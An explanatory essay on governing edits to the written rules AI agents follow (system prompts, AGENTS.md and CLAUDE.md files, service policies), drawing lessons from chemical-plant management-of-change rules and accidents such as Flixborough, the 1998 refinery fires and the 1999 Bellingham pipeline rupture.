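# Managing changes to the written rules that AI agents follow

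## Rule documents for AI agents and why editing them is a change to the system

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database, and lets the model act through them over many steps. Rule documents govern much of what an agent does. These are texts in ordinary language that the agent reads and treats as authoritative for what it may or must do, such as which tests to run before changing code, when to refund a customer, and what to leave unpublished until a person agrees. Operators like rule documents because anyone who can write can change them. This also means that one person can alter a working system by rewording a sentence, with no engineer involved and no record except the new wording. In a chemical plant, someone has to review and authorise a new type of valve before a fitter installs it. Whether changes to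 rule documents need similar review and authorisation depends on how their wording affects the agent's actions.

### Four kinds of rule document

A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model ahead of the user's messages. It may be as simple as "You are a helpful assistant". *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that forbids content about real public figures, which should lead the model to refuse a student who wants an essay on Taylor Swift. Several parties contribute instructions at this level. The company that makes the model sets rules that nobody downstream can override, the developer of an application adds more, and users' standing preferences rank last.

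Coding agents also take instructions from files in a repository, the shared folder that holds a software project and its history. The common format is a plain text file named AGENTS.md. OpenAI's main repository had 88 of these files at one count on the AGENTS.md website. *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent Codex, gives examples ranging from housekeeping (run the tests after modifying JavaScript files) to security (never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an equivalent file named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic advises writing rules concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly".

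A persona file sets an agent's character. In OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, this file is named SOUL.md. OpenClaw advises users to reserve it for voice and style and to put operating rules in AGENTS.md, but the division is hard to keep. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes an instruction about tone, "Have opinions", and a few lines later a limit on what the agent may do, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". Someone who rewrites the file to make the agent more fun could delete that limit without noticing.

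The fourth kind is the business policy that a customer-service agent has to apply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests agents on τ-bench, a collection of simulated service tasks with written rules about refunds, change fees and similar matters. In its successor, τ²-bench, some tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to act, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that a pass depends partly on the final state of the company's database. Suppose a policy says, "Refund a ticket if the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking." If someone changes 24 to 48, the agent will give refunds that it would have refused before the edit.

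### From text to action

The text of a rule document is stored in a repository, on one developer's laptop, in a company's document system or inside an application's source code. An edit at first changes only that copy.

Next, the harness combines the rule with a great deal of other text. "Harness" is Anthropic's word for the software around the model that supplies its tools, loads its memory and controls its permissions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) measured how much text the harness sends. They ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, gave each the same 21-character placeholder as a user prompt, and intercepted the first request each sent to its main model. In the latest Claude Code request, the system prompt took up 9,517 of 74,078 characters, or 13%, and tool descriptions took up 77%. Some tool descriptions contain rules of their own. One is 19,290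 characters long and restricts the tool to cases where the user has explicitly asked for several agents to work together. A reviewer who looked only at the system prompt would miss that restriction. The captures came from an empty folder, so in real use the request would also include the project's own instruction files.

The harness then loads the assembled text into the model's context, the material the model uses to produce its next output. An edit takes effect only once the edited text is loaded. The harness loads some texts at the start of a task and others later, when the agent opens a particular folder or looks something up. For example, *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) lists policy retrieval among the tools that service agents in τ²-bench can call mid-conversation. OpenClaw puts its files into the prompt each time the agent wakes, according to the Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*.

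| Text | When an edit reaches the model |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | At the next session, or once the user clears the conversation or compacts it (replaces its history with a summary) |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | When the agent first opens a file in that subfolder; a conversation that already holds the old text keeps it until compaction |
| Text added to Claude Code's system prompt at launch | In new conversations; by default a resumed conversation keeps its old prompt until compaction |
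| AGENTS.md in Codex | At the next run |
| AGENTS.md in OpenClaw | At the agent's next turn |
| A policy the agent looks up with a tool | At the next lookup |

The Claude Code rows are based on Anthropic's notes on caching. For a while after an edit, sessions that were already running still use the old rule, while new sessions use the new one. Someone who corrects a dangerous instruction therefore has to restart or compact the running sessions as well as save the file.

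Then the model interprets the text. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. In some systems, separate software makes a last check and blocks forbidden actions regardless of the model's decision.

An edit can fail before the model interprets it. By default, Claude Code skips a project's AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md or a private CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it, so a developer who keeps personal notes in a CLAUDE.local.md switches off the team's shared rules on that machine. Codex skips an AGENTS.md if there is an AGENTS.override.md in the same folder. It also stops adding instruction files at a combined limit, 32 KiB by default. The *AGENTS.md Reference* from anywhere-agents, a small open-source project, reports that the project's file had grown through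 patches to 74.6 KB in one repository, so code reviews under the default limit ran without the section on Git safety. An edit can also widen a rule by mistake. If the header that limits a Claude Code rule to certain files contains a syntax error, Claude Code ignores the header and applies the rule everywhere.

Claude Code has a command that shows which rules loaded, and Codex records this in a session log. Checking takes a minute, and until someone does it, the team can't be sure that a saved edit has loaded.

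### How this differs from editing a program

Rules written in prose aren't checked for mistakes the way code is. A programmer who leaves out a bracket usually finds out at once, because the compiler, the software that translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects the file. The Bau Lab describes OpenClaw's files as having "no compilation step, no schema, no deploy". A sentence that contradicts the one above it, or names a command that somebody deleted last year, loads without an error.

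Running the agent once is a weak basis for approving an edit to its rules. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) made two identical copies of a real software project, added a twelve-line AGENTS.md to one, and gave the same coding agent the same two tasks in each. With a single run per copy, the file appeared to make the harder task 44% slower and 41% more expensive. When Griffiths ran every condition five times and took medians, the file instead helped on both tasks, by 9 to 10% on the harder one. Five runs with one agent on one repository are too few to say how much instruction files help in general. However, they show that the result of a single trial can look convincing and still be wrong.

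Some failures cannot be fixed by rewording an agent's instructions. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) describe one in *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows*. They built an agent to publish podcast scripts by opening a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the project. The agent failed intermittently, and it kept failing in ways they could not reproduce even as they refined the instructions and added advice on recovering from one particular error message. They got a stable result by replacing the general-purpose tool connection with a dedicated function. For steps that need no language reasoning, they recommend not using a model at all.

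A rule's effect can also change when its text does not. A new model may respond differently to the same words, and Anthropic now supplies an audit command that looks for, among other things, instructions written for older models. The text around the rule can change too. Paixão and colleagues examined 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases and found that 29% changed an instruction or a tool definition. Claude Code's policy on comments in code changed five times. For a long stretch it banned them, in capital letters, unless the user asked for them. A later policy was to match the density of comments already in the file. If a team had written "always comment your functions" to counteract the ban, its rule would then have conflicted with a different default, and none of the team's own edits would have explained the result.

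Developers often don't record why they made such revisions. The four open-source agents in the study have public development records, and in 48% of the changes the researchers traced, the developers explained why they revised the text itself. Without an explanation, a later maintainer can't easily tell whether an odd sentence is a lasting requirement or a patch for a model that nobody uses any more.

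### Terms for managing edits

Management of change is the process-safety practice of reviewing, authorising and recording a change before making it. It developed in industrial plants, where a modification that looks minor to the person making it can disrupt equipment elsewhere.

A baseline is the approved, recorded state of a system or document that people compare later states against. For a rule document, the baseline needs to include the saved file, the model version, the harness release and the other instructions loaded with the file, because the same sentence can lead an agent to behave differently under another model or alongside other text.

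Drift is any gap that opens between the approved rule, the text the agent actually loads, the facts the rule describes, and the agent's behaviour. It comes in four kinds, which call for different repairs:

- Approval drift: the stored file departs from the version that someone approved. An unreviewed edit causes it, and so does keeping two copies, which in the case of anywhere-agents had come to differ by 81 lines.
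- Loading drift: the file is correct, but the model receives a truncated or outdated version of it, or none. Codex's size limit and Claude Code's long-running sessions both produce it.
- Factual drift: the text stays put while the world moves. The rule still names a test command that the team has retired, or a manager who has left.
- Behavioural drift: the text and the facts hold, and the agent begins to act differently. A change of model is the obvious cause.

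Policy-as-code means writing rules in a formal language that a program evaluates, with the same result each time for the same input. "Refunds above 200 dollars need a manager's approval" translates well into such a language. Some rules will still need to be written in prose because they don't translate well, such as "Use good judgement with upset customers."

### Whether such texts control anything reliably

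Governments have started to treat system prompts as something to regulate, and Neumann and colleagues examined whether the evidence supports doing so. They found only eight policy documents that deal substantively with system prompts, and they studied the American and European approaches closely. In the United States, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to federal agencies show ideological neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, among other means. The guidance that followed in December mentions system prompts in several places but not in its section on model evaluations. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI links system prompts more closely to testing, since evaluators are to receive the prompt along with the model's other specifications. But it doesn't require version numbers, a log of changes or a new evaluation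 when the prompt changes, so an evaluator could assess a prompt that the provider has already replaced.

According to the researchers, both approaches assume that a reader can use an instruction to infer what its author intended and to predict what the model will do. They conclude that neither assumption reliably holds.

The evidence is a review of 287 papers from 2022 to 2025, which sorted claims about what system-level instructions achieve into supportive and critical. Researchers largely agreed that instructions can induce a given behaviour (148 supportive claims, 11 critical), but largely doubted that the effects stay stable across contexts and over time (12 supportive, 72 critical). They also largely doubted that models respond uniformly to different phrasings (1 supportive, 52 critical).

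Counting claims is a rough measure because it gives a careful experiment and a passing remark the same weight. The search also closed in December 2025, so the papers describe models older than those now in use. There are strong results on the other side as well. One study in the review found that firmly worded system prompts could push the rate of a misaligned behaviour to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. Neumann and colleagues argue that more capable models will not settle the matter by themselves, because a prompt expresses what its author wants and only observation shows what the system does. That seems right even on the most generous view of recent models. Some prompts control behaviour almost completely and others have almost no effect, and it is hard to tell which by reading them.

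For people who manage edits, this means showing that the system behaves as intended, rather than that the wording is right. The researchers recommend keeping versions, recording the reason for each change, testing against clear thresholds before release, and testing different parties' instructions together. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already does a little of this. In a trial of AI-assisted procurement, it has put the prompts under the same change controls as the models and data.

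The serious objection to treating every edit as a change to the system is the extra work. According to a paper in the review, documenting every minor change extensively adds needless overhead, while documenting too little leaves nobody able to trace what a change did. An organisation therefore needs a way to decide which edits to document fully. It can't rely on the size of the edit, because models can respond differently to "must" and "should".

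## The United States process-safety rule on management of change

In chemical plants, too, the size of a modification is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Since 1992, American employers who handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to review every change to a process except a replacement in kind, meaning a substitution that meets the original design specification. The requirement covers written instructions as well as pipes and valves.

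### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

In 1974 Nypro was making a raw material for nylon at Flixborough, England. Its plant passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through six reactors at 155°C and under pressure. On 27 March the fifth reactor began to leak through a crack about six feet long. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove it, connect the fourth reactor to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant. The official inquiry concluded that nobody at the meeting saw the pipe as more than "a routine plumbing job" (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975).

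The openings were 28 inches across, and the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings also stood at different heights, so workers welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows, which are flexible joints. Under pressure, a bent pipe in that position tends to turn and push the bellows sideways, a load they are not designed to take. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated the sideways force or consulted the manufacturer's guide, which warned against this arrangement.

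Nypro's staff tested the pipe for leaks by filling it with nitrogen to 9 kg/cm². But the plant's safety valve opened only at 11 kg/cm², and a strength test to the British Standard would have used a still higher pressure. The inquiry thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. A team that edits an agent's instruction file and checks only that the new text loads is doing something similar to Nypro's leak test.

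The plant restarted on 1 April and ran for two months with no trouble from the pipe. On 1 June the pipe failed, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded, killing 28 people and damaging 1,821 houses. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant.

### How written procedures came into the rule

American regulation followed later accidents, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress ordered a safety standard for chemical processes, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued one two years later. In the notice announcing it, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA described managing change as one of the most important parts of a safety programme,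 because many of the incidents it had reviewed followed some change to the process. It gave Flixborough as its example.

Both Congress's list of what the standard must cover and OSHA's first draft named chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities as things whose changes employers had to manage, but not procedures. In its comments on the draft, Air Products and Chemicals objected that this covered only physical changes. It wanted a modified operating procedure to get "the same scrutiny as a piping change". OSHA replied that it had always intended to cover changes to procedures, and added the word "procedures" to remove any doubt.

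That makes the rule a close precedent for managing rule documents. An operating procedure tells someone in ordinary language what to do, within what limits, and when to stop. For more than thirty years, the rule has required employers to treat changes to these procedures the same way as changes to the plant itself.

### What an employer has to do

The requirement is paragraph (l) of OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It applies to processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of certain flammable gases and liquids, with exceptions such as retail facilities. The latest amendment OSHA lists is from February 2013. The 1992 notice quotes two of the paragraph's clauses in full, and their current text differs by one "s" and one "the".

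The first clause requires employers to establish and follow written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect a covered process. It exempts replacements in kind, which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". OSHA took this definition almost word for word from Exxon, which had pointed out that the term did not mean the same brand and model number. A pump from another maker can therefore qualify, while a valve that looks the same but is made of brass instead of steel may not. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* gives that valve swap as an example of a subtle change whose effect on operating procedures someone needs to evaluate.

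The second clause lists five matters that the employer must address before any change. The Flixborough bypass predates the rule by eighteen years but illustrates the purpose of each.

| Matter to address | What happened at Flixborough |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Staff checked that a straight pipe could carry the flow and hold the pressure. They did no calculations for the bent pipe they built. |
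| Impact on safety and health | The meeting did not discuss possible design problems. |
| Modifications to operating procedures | During start-up, some technicians let the pressure rise above its normal level before venting it. This was safe in the original plant, and it continued after the bypass went in. |
| Time period for the change | The pipe was still in use two months later, when it failed. |
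| Authorisation | Managers approved the bypass while the post of works engineer was vacant. None of the senior staff could recognise the engineering problem. |

The rule lets the employer decide how deep the review should be. In its guidance, OSHA suggests a checklist and an authorised reviewer may be enough where the impact is "minor and well understood", as long as the people affected are told about the change. For a complex change, it suggests a formal hazard study, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

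Next, the employer must inform and train everyone whose work the change affects before the process restarts. Some companies wanted to limit this requirement to the staff who operate the process. OSHA refused, because a maintenance worker or contractor who doesn't know about a change can cause an accident by doing the job as before. The last two clauses require the employer to update the operating procedures and the process safety information (the plant's file of chemical hazards, safe limits and equipment diagrams) if the change makes them out of date.

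The standard's requirements for operating procedures support paragraph (l). The procedures must cover each phase of operation, including temporary operations and emergency shutdown. They must also give the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them, and the steps for bringing the process back within them. Employers must review the procedures as often as necessary and certify every year that they are current and accurate. This yearly check guards against the equivalent of factual drift in a rule document.

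The other duty is a safety review before start-up. Someone must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that the procedures are in place and adequate, that training is complete, and that the employer has met the requirements of paragraph (l). This catches differences between the approved change and the installed one. For an existing plant, however, the duty applies only when a modification is significant enough to alter the process safety information, so an edit to a procedure alone may not trigger it. A version of the rule for AI agents would be better without that condition, because an approved edit can easily fail to load.

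### Two accidents without a new piece of equipment

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but has no power to regulate. In its 2001 bulletin *Management of Change*, the CSB used two accidents from 1998 to argue that companies sometimes applied the practice to physical alterations but overlooked departures from normal operation.

The first was at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. One unit there filled tall drums with hot, tarry oil. Workers cooled the oil with steam and then water until it set into a coal-like solid they could cut out. On 24 November a storm cut the power and stopped the steam while one drum was about 7% full. The oil in the feed pipe began to solidify and blocked the usual route for steam. In a similar incident in 1996, workers opened a partly filled drum and a torrent of water, oil and solids came out. An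 internal team then recommended writing a procedure for such drums, but the refinery never completed it.

The supervisor let the drum stand overnight and met the operators in the morning to decide how to empty it. No engineer was present. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outer surface read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. The group decided it was safe to open the drum after injecting some steam. They kept the number of people small and gave breathing apparatus to the workers who removed the bolts. But only the material near the wall had cooled, and a heat calculation would have shown that the whole mass needed weeks to cool. When the operator lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour escaped and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

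These people knew the job was unusual and took precautions, but they had no way to recognise that improvising a method was itself a change and required people with other skills. According to the CSB, a team with experience of operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations could have prevented the fire. The CSB recommended giving staff defined limits for normal operation so that they can tell when they are outside them. There was also time for a review, since neither accident was an emergency that required a rapid decision.

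The other accident resulted from a written instruction that didn't say how long to apply steam. At a CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore, sludge had blocked the outlet at the bottom of a reactor. Two supervisors agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. One of them wrote a one-line instruction telling the night shift to use steam to clear the plug, and spoke briefly with the night supervisor at the handover. The night supervisor took this to mean a continuous flow and had an operator start one. Within minutes the steam reacted with aluminium compounds in the sludge and the reactor exploded, injuring four people and causing an estimated $13 million of damage.

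### Evidence that the practice reduces accidents

Accidents caused by badly managed changes are easy to find. Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that the primary cause was a change after commissioning in 20% of them and an inadequate specification in 44%. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats this analysis unchanged from its 1995 edition, so the incidents date from 1995 or earlier, and only about seven of them were attributed to changes after commissioning. Because the analysis covers only incidents, it also leaves out unreviewed changes that did no harm.

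It is harder to show that reviewing changes prevents accidents. The best figures available here come from South Korea, which began enforcing its own process-safety rule in 1996. Kwon (2006), in *The effectiveness of process safety management (PSM) regulation for chemical industry*, reports that the accident rate and the number of deaths fell over the rule's first seven years. This before-and-after comparison covers a whole programme, in which managing change is one of twelve elements, so it cannot separate the effect of change reviews from that of better training or newer equipment.

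Yoo and Shim (2023) come closer in *Evaluating the Efficiency of the Process Safety Management System*, because they break accidents down by the cause that government inspectors recorded. Failures in managing change accounted for 15 cases (8.9%) in the column for 1998 and 3 cases (2.3%) in the column for 2021. Over the same period, the share inspectors attributed to operating procedures rose from 13.7% to 49.2%. Yoo and Shim take the fall in change-management failures as a sign that plants now manage change adequately.

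That reading is uncertain for several reasons. The 2021 column probably covers all of 2005 to 2021, because it adds up to 130 cases, the study's total for that period, and only 14 accidents happened in 2021. The columns may therefore not be comparable. The number of workplaces under the rule also grew from 788 in 2005 to 2,145 in 2021, and the government clarified its definition of a major accident during that time. Inspectors who find a badly revised procedure have to choose between two categories, so some failures in managing change may now be counted under operating procedures.

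Yoo and Shim also link poor safety grades to accidents, because workplaces with fewer than 100 employees get worse grades and had 36% of the accidents. But those workplaces were 61% of graded workplaces in 2021, so they had proportionally fewer accidents than larger ones. The study therefore gives little support for the link, though it doesn't show that poor grades are harmless, since large plants tend to have more equipment that can fail.

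None of this evidence compares plants that review changes with similar plants that don't. The case for reviewing changes rests mainly on investigations of accidents in which an ordinary check would have exposed the fault. These are decent evidence that review can catch serious errors, but how often it does so and what it costs are unknown.

### How the practice fails, and what practitioners do about it

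A review can't help if nobody recognises the change. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) says that failing to identify a change that affects safety is a primary cause of many accidents. At Flixborough, before the bypass was installed, workers dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the reactor, and nitrates in the water slowly cracked the steel. Mundy, a chemical engineer, writes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that a review might not have caught this, because it might have required both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes. Mundy finds that companies still tend to treat managing change as an engineering matter and to neglect changes that start elsewhere.

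Management-of-change reviews often leave out staff changes. Flixborough's works engineer left early in 1974, and the company had not found a replacement when it built the bypass. The CSB has called for management-of-change reviews of organisational changes, but paragraph (l) does not mention such changes. For a rule document, the equivalent would be losing the only person who knows why an odd sentence is there.

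A like-for-like replacement can miss a chance to fix a fault in the old equipment. CSB's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management* describes a drum at the Texas City refinery that Amoco, then the owner, replaced with an identical one in 1997. Amoco's own safety standards recommended connecting such drums to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, when making a major modification of this kind. The new drum was not connected to a flare, and on the day of a later accident it released flammable material straight into the air.

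OSHA warns in its guidance that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it. The same review procedure should ensure that equipment and instructions return to their original state afterwards. Mundy suggests that managers count how many temporary changes are in place and how many are past their due date. An instruction added to a prompt to work around a fault in one model is also a temporary change, but it seldom has a due date.

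Approval can also be reduced to collecting signatures. Mundy proposes technical remedies, such as a database that accepts a signature only from someone with the right competence. Mundy also recommends that reviewers be independent enough of the proposer to object, that the seniority of the approver match the remaining risk, and that auditors check how good the reviews are as well as whether they took place. *Root Causes of MOC System Failures and Industry Best Practice Solutions*, which draws on evaluations of more than 100 management-of-change systems, also looks for failures in how companies design, introduce, carry out and monitor these systems.

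Mundy acknowledges that more rigour can slow the process, which delays safety improvements and tempts people to bypass it. Some companies therefore have an emergency route, in which whoever is competent and on duty reviews the change quickly and a full assessment follows at the first opportunity. This works only if someone competent is always on duty.

### Whether a reworded sentence can be a replacement in kind

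Paragraph (l) covers changes to procedures but exempts replacements in kind, so in principle an employer could claim the exemption for a rewritten instruction. If the same exemption applied to rule documents, people could skip the review for many small edits.

The argument in favour starts from Exxon's point that a replacement need not be identical as long as it satisfies the specification. Suppose an airline's specification for its refund rule is that customers get a refund for any cancellation within 24 hours of booking and none after that. "Refund a ticket if the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking" and "If a customer cancels within 24 hours of booking, refund the ticket" both appear to satisfy it. OSHA's own added "s" and missing "the" changed nobody's duties. A practical worry is that if correcting a typing error takes a week, people will edit the file without telling anyone.

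However, an engineer can check a valve's material and pressure rating before installing it, whereas a sentence has no rating and its effect can vary with the model and the surrounding text. Someone has to run the agent to find out whether the new wording satisfies the specification, and by then the review has already begun. The author's confidence that two wordings mean the same thing is weak evidence, as the note about steam in Baltimore shows. Many rule documents also have no specification for the new sentence to satisfy.

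The argument against the exemption seems stronger for rewordings. The exemption fits better when someone restores the exact text of an approved version and the rest of the baseline has not changed, although this also restores any fault in the old version, as with the drum at Texas City.

For other small edits, OSHA's checklist for minor and well-understood changes is a better model than the exemption. Evidence that an edit is well understood could come from a regression set, a fixed collection of test cases run before and after a change to see which outcomes differ. The team would need to run each case several times, and matching results would be evidence only about the situations in the set. The team could then approve a typo correction in minutes, recording who approved it and the test results.

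## Three infrastructure failures that followed a routine change

Approving a change quickly is safe only if the tests could have exposed a fault. In 1999 a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington. Employees had reset a safety valve six months earlier, and a colleague had added records to the control computer's database less than half an hour before the burst. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike updated one data file and crashed millions of Windows computers. All three changes were routine, and nobody tried the changed part under realistic conditions before relying on it.

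### A database edit on a live pipeline

The Olympic Pipe Line Company's pipeline burst at about 3:28 pm on 10 June 1999 and released about 237,000 gallons of petrol into a creek that runs through a park. The petrol caught fire an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns, and an eighteen-year-old man drowned, probably after the fumes overcame him.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a five-part probable cause in *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002): damage by a building contractor, a misjudged pipe inspection, untested safety devices, a valve that kept closing without anyone finding out why, and database work on a live control system. The board's acting chair, Carol Carmody, described a "litany of failures all around", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB faults pipeline firm in deadly 1999 explosion* (2002).

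Olympic ran the line from a control centre in Renton, nearly 100 miles downstream of the break. The computers there were operational technology, meaning hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. They read the sensors along the line about every three seconds and sent the controllers' commands to pumps and valves. One computer was active, and a second was on standby with an identical copy of the data.

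That afternoon, a pipeline controller temporarily assigned as system administrator was adding two records for pump vibration readings to the database on the computer running the pipeline. He had no formal training in the control software, which allowed staff to add records while the pipeline was operating. The NTSB's account mentions no review or approval of the new records, and nobody tested them on a separate machine first.

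At about 3:10 the computer began to log errors related to that database. The administrator rechecked the records, found nothing wrong, decided the cause was something else, and left the room. The NTSB thinks he should have warned his supervisor and the controllers then. One controller was about to switch the flow to a different delivery point, which normally raises the pressure for a while, and he might have acted differently if warned.

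As the pressure rose, the controller tried the usual remedy of starting a second pump at an unstaffed station, but the computer did not carry out the command. By then it was reading the sensors only every 30 seconds, and two minutes later the interval had grown to more than 400 seconds. The controller telephoned an electrician at another station, who shut down a pump there. Meanwhile, the pressure triggered automatic protections that closed a valve at the entrance to Bayview, a storage terminal Olympic had opened six months earlier, and blocked the flow. The pressure behind the valve jumped from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch (psi) in about a minute, and the pipe burst about 23 miles upstream.

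The system had already copied the new records to the standby computer. The administrator tried to delete them before switching over, but the standby never worked properly. The control system recovered only after a supervisor deleted the records from the original computer, about 20 minutes after the rupture.

### How Olympic found the leak

Nobody in the control room knew the pipe had burst. The valve at Bayview had closed by itself 41 times since December, and each time staff had restarted the line without trouble. The sudden drop in pressure would have revealed the rupture, but the recording of it was on the standby computer, which the administrator had switched off again. Olympic also hadn't finished the screen for displaying pressures at Bayview.

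The company's manual called for a section-by-section pressure test before any restart that followed an unintended valve closure with no obvious leak. The supervisor apparently saw no need for further checks and approved a restart. The controller reopened the valve at 4:11 and started pumping again a few minutes later. At 4:24 a driver rang the emergency number to report a smell so strong that it was hard to breathe.

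Olympic had leak-detection software, but it relied on data from the control computer and needed at least 15 minutes of readings to work. It gave an alert at 4:29. A minute and a half later the controller started another pump. At about the same time, an Olympic employee on his way home rang to report petrol fumes at the creek, and by 4:34 the controller had closed the valves around the break. Olympic estimated that a third of the petrol escaped because of the restart.

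The NTSB could not establish what the controller had seen on his screens or why he acted as he did. He declined to be interviewed because of a criminal investigation. He had 16 years' experience and good appraisals.

### How certain the link to the edit is

The NTSB concludes that the database work "likely" caused the slowdown, mainly because of the timing. The trouble began minutes after the administrator added the records and ended after the supervisor deleted them, and the system had not behaved that way before. While the supervisor was deleting the records, the administrator also noticed a typing error in them that he said had not been there when he created them.

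However, engineers later put faulty records into the database repeatedly and could not reproduce the slowdown. The computers were also using 75 to 80% of their capacity on average, and NTSB could not determine whether this mattered. All the operators shared one login with full administrator powers, so nobody could tell from the logs who had done what. Twenty log files were missing, including one that covered the slowdown, and no employee NTSB interviewed could explain why. NTSB expects that the exact fault will probably never be known.

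It still criticised the practice. In its view, live edits were not prudent just because the software permitted them, and testing the records on a separate computer might have revealed errors before they affected the pipeline. It recommended that the federal pipeline regulator advise every operator with such a control system to set up a separate computer for making and testing changes. Olympic had already done so after the accident. The regulator had also ordered the company to monitor the control system for at least a year after its last modification and report any anomaly within two weeks.

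The lesson for rule documents is to keep a copy that the edit cannot reach, so that the new wording can be tested and the old wording restored. Saving a change to an OpenClaw agent's AGENTS.md alters a working agent at its next turn, and an automatically synchronised backup will soon contain the same change. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the vibration records were not instructions. They apparently did harm by slowing the computer, which the controllers noticed within minutes, whereas an agent with a bad rule usually responds as promptly as before.

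### The damaged pipe and the new terminal

A sound pipe would probably have survived the loss of control. Modelling after the accident put the pressure at the break at 1,433 psi, slightly below the 1,440 psi that Olympic allowed there. The same section had passed a test at 1,820 psi in 1966.

Investigators found 33 gouges in about 20 feet of pipe. The break began at a gouge that had removed a fifth of the wall's thickness. The NTSB traced the damage to IMCO General Construction, which had dug around the pipeline in 1994 while extending a water treatment plant. IMCO dug close to the pipe at least four times without Olympic's knowledge or without an Olympic employee present.

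Olympic later had good reason to look, because inspection devices sent through the pipe in 1996 and 1997 found defects that a 1991 inspection had not. The company planned to dig, found the ground too wet, and then dropped the plan. The employee who judged the defects minor used a calculation meant for corrosion, which understates the danger of a gouge. He also didn't check when the water pipes shown crossing the line were installed. He would have learned about the construction work from the date.

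The Bayview terminal was a much larger change than the database edit, and Olympic managed it poorly too. Olympic did not repeat its 1991 study of pressure surges to see how the new terminal would affect the line. The controllers said they received no formal training on Bayview because managers thought it was not fundamentally different from the company's other stations. The controllers' manual predated the terminal and Olympic had not updated it, which is a case of factual drift. Controllers complained to supervisors and engineers about the repeated shutdowns and mostly learned to handle them by trial and error.

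Federal inspectors visited in March 1999, three months before the accident, and did not find the problem. Olympic had not recorded the valve closures as abnormal, so the inspectors had no record of abnormal operations to examine.

According to the NTSB, the accident would not have happened if the pipe had been undamaged, and probably would not have happened if the control system had kept working. The database edit therefore did not burst the pipeline on its own. It probably contributed by depriving the controllers of the means they had used 41 times before to keep the pressure down.

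### The relief valve that passed its test

The relief valve stood just inside the terminal. If the pressure there rose too high, the valve was supposed to open and divert petrol into a tank, so that the entrance valve, which closed at 700 psi, would not shut off the whole line. A small control unit called the pilot sensed the pressure and opened the relief valve at a threshold set by a spring inside the pilot.

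The manufacturer misread the order and supplied the valve set to 100 psi. This setting was stamped on the pilot, but nobody at Olympic noticed until December 1998, when staff filled the terminal's pipes and the valve opened far too early. They had the manufacturer's literature but did not consult it. They knew that the spring limited the range of settings, so a mechanic fitted another spring that a colleague had in his truck and turned the setting up to 700 psi.

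Olympic then ordered new springs for this valve and three like it. The springs that arrived were identical to the ones the manufacturer had originally fitted. The same spring worked at either 70 to 180 psi or 350 to 650 psi, depending on the piston, cover and seal around it, which Olympic had not changed. An employee of the parts supplier discovered this in January and faxed the details to a colleague, who was certain he had told Olympic. The Olympic mechanic whom the NTSB interviewed said he never received the information.

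It is unclear who approved the new setting. The engineering manager was on site and directed the search for the fault, but he later refused to answer the NTSB's questions. The mechanic did report the setting to the engineering group.

He had also tested his work by isolating the pilot from the valve and applying pressure with a hydraulic pump. He saw the pilot respond at the right pressure several times, but this did not show whether the valve itself would open. When investigators tested the whole valve in a laboratory, it stayed shut at almost 800 psi. An X-ray showed that the high setting had fully compressed the spring, so the pilot could not work reliably. The same valve worked with the correct high-pressure pilot.

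Federal rules required Olympic to test each safety device under conditions close to actual operation before using the new terminal. Olympic said that the mechanic's method was common in the industry and met the rules. The NTSB recommended that the regulator spell out what an adequate test involves. A contractor later tested relief valves across Olympic's system and found that they opened at pressures 8 to 130 psi above their pilots' settings.

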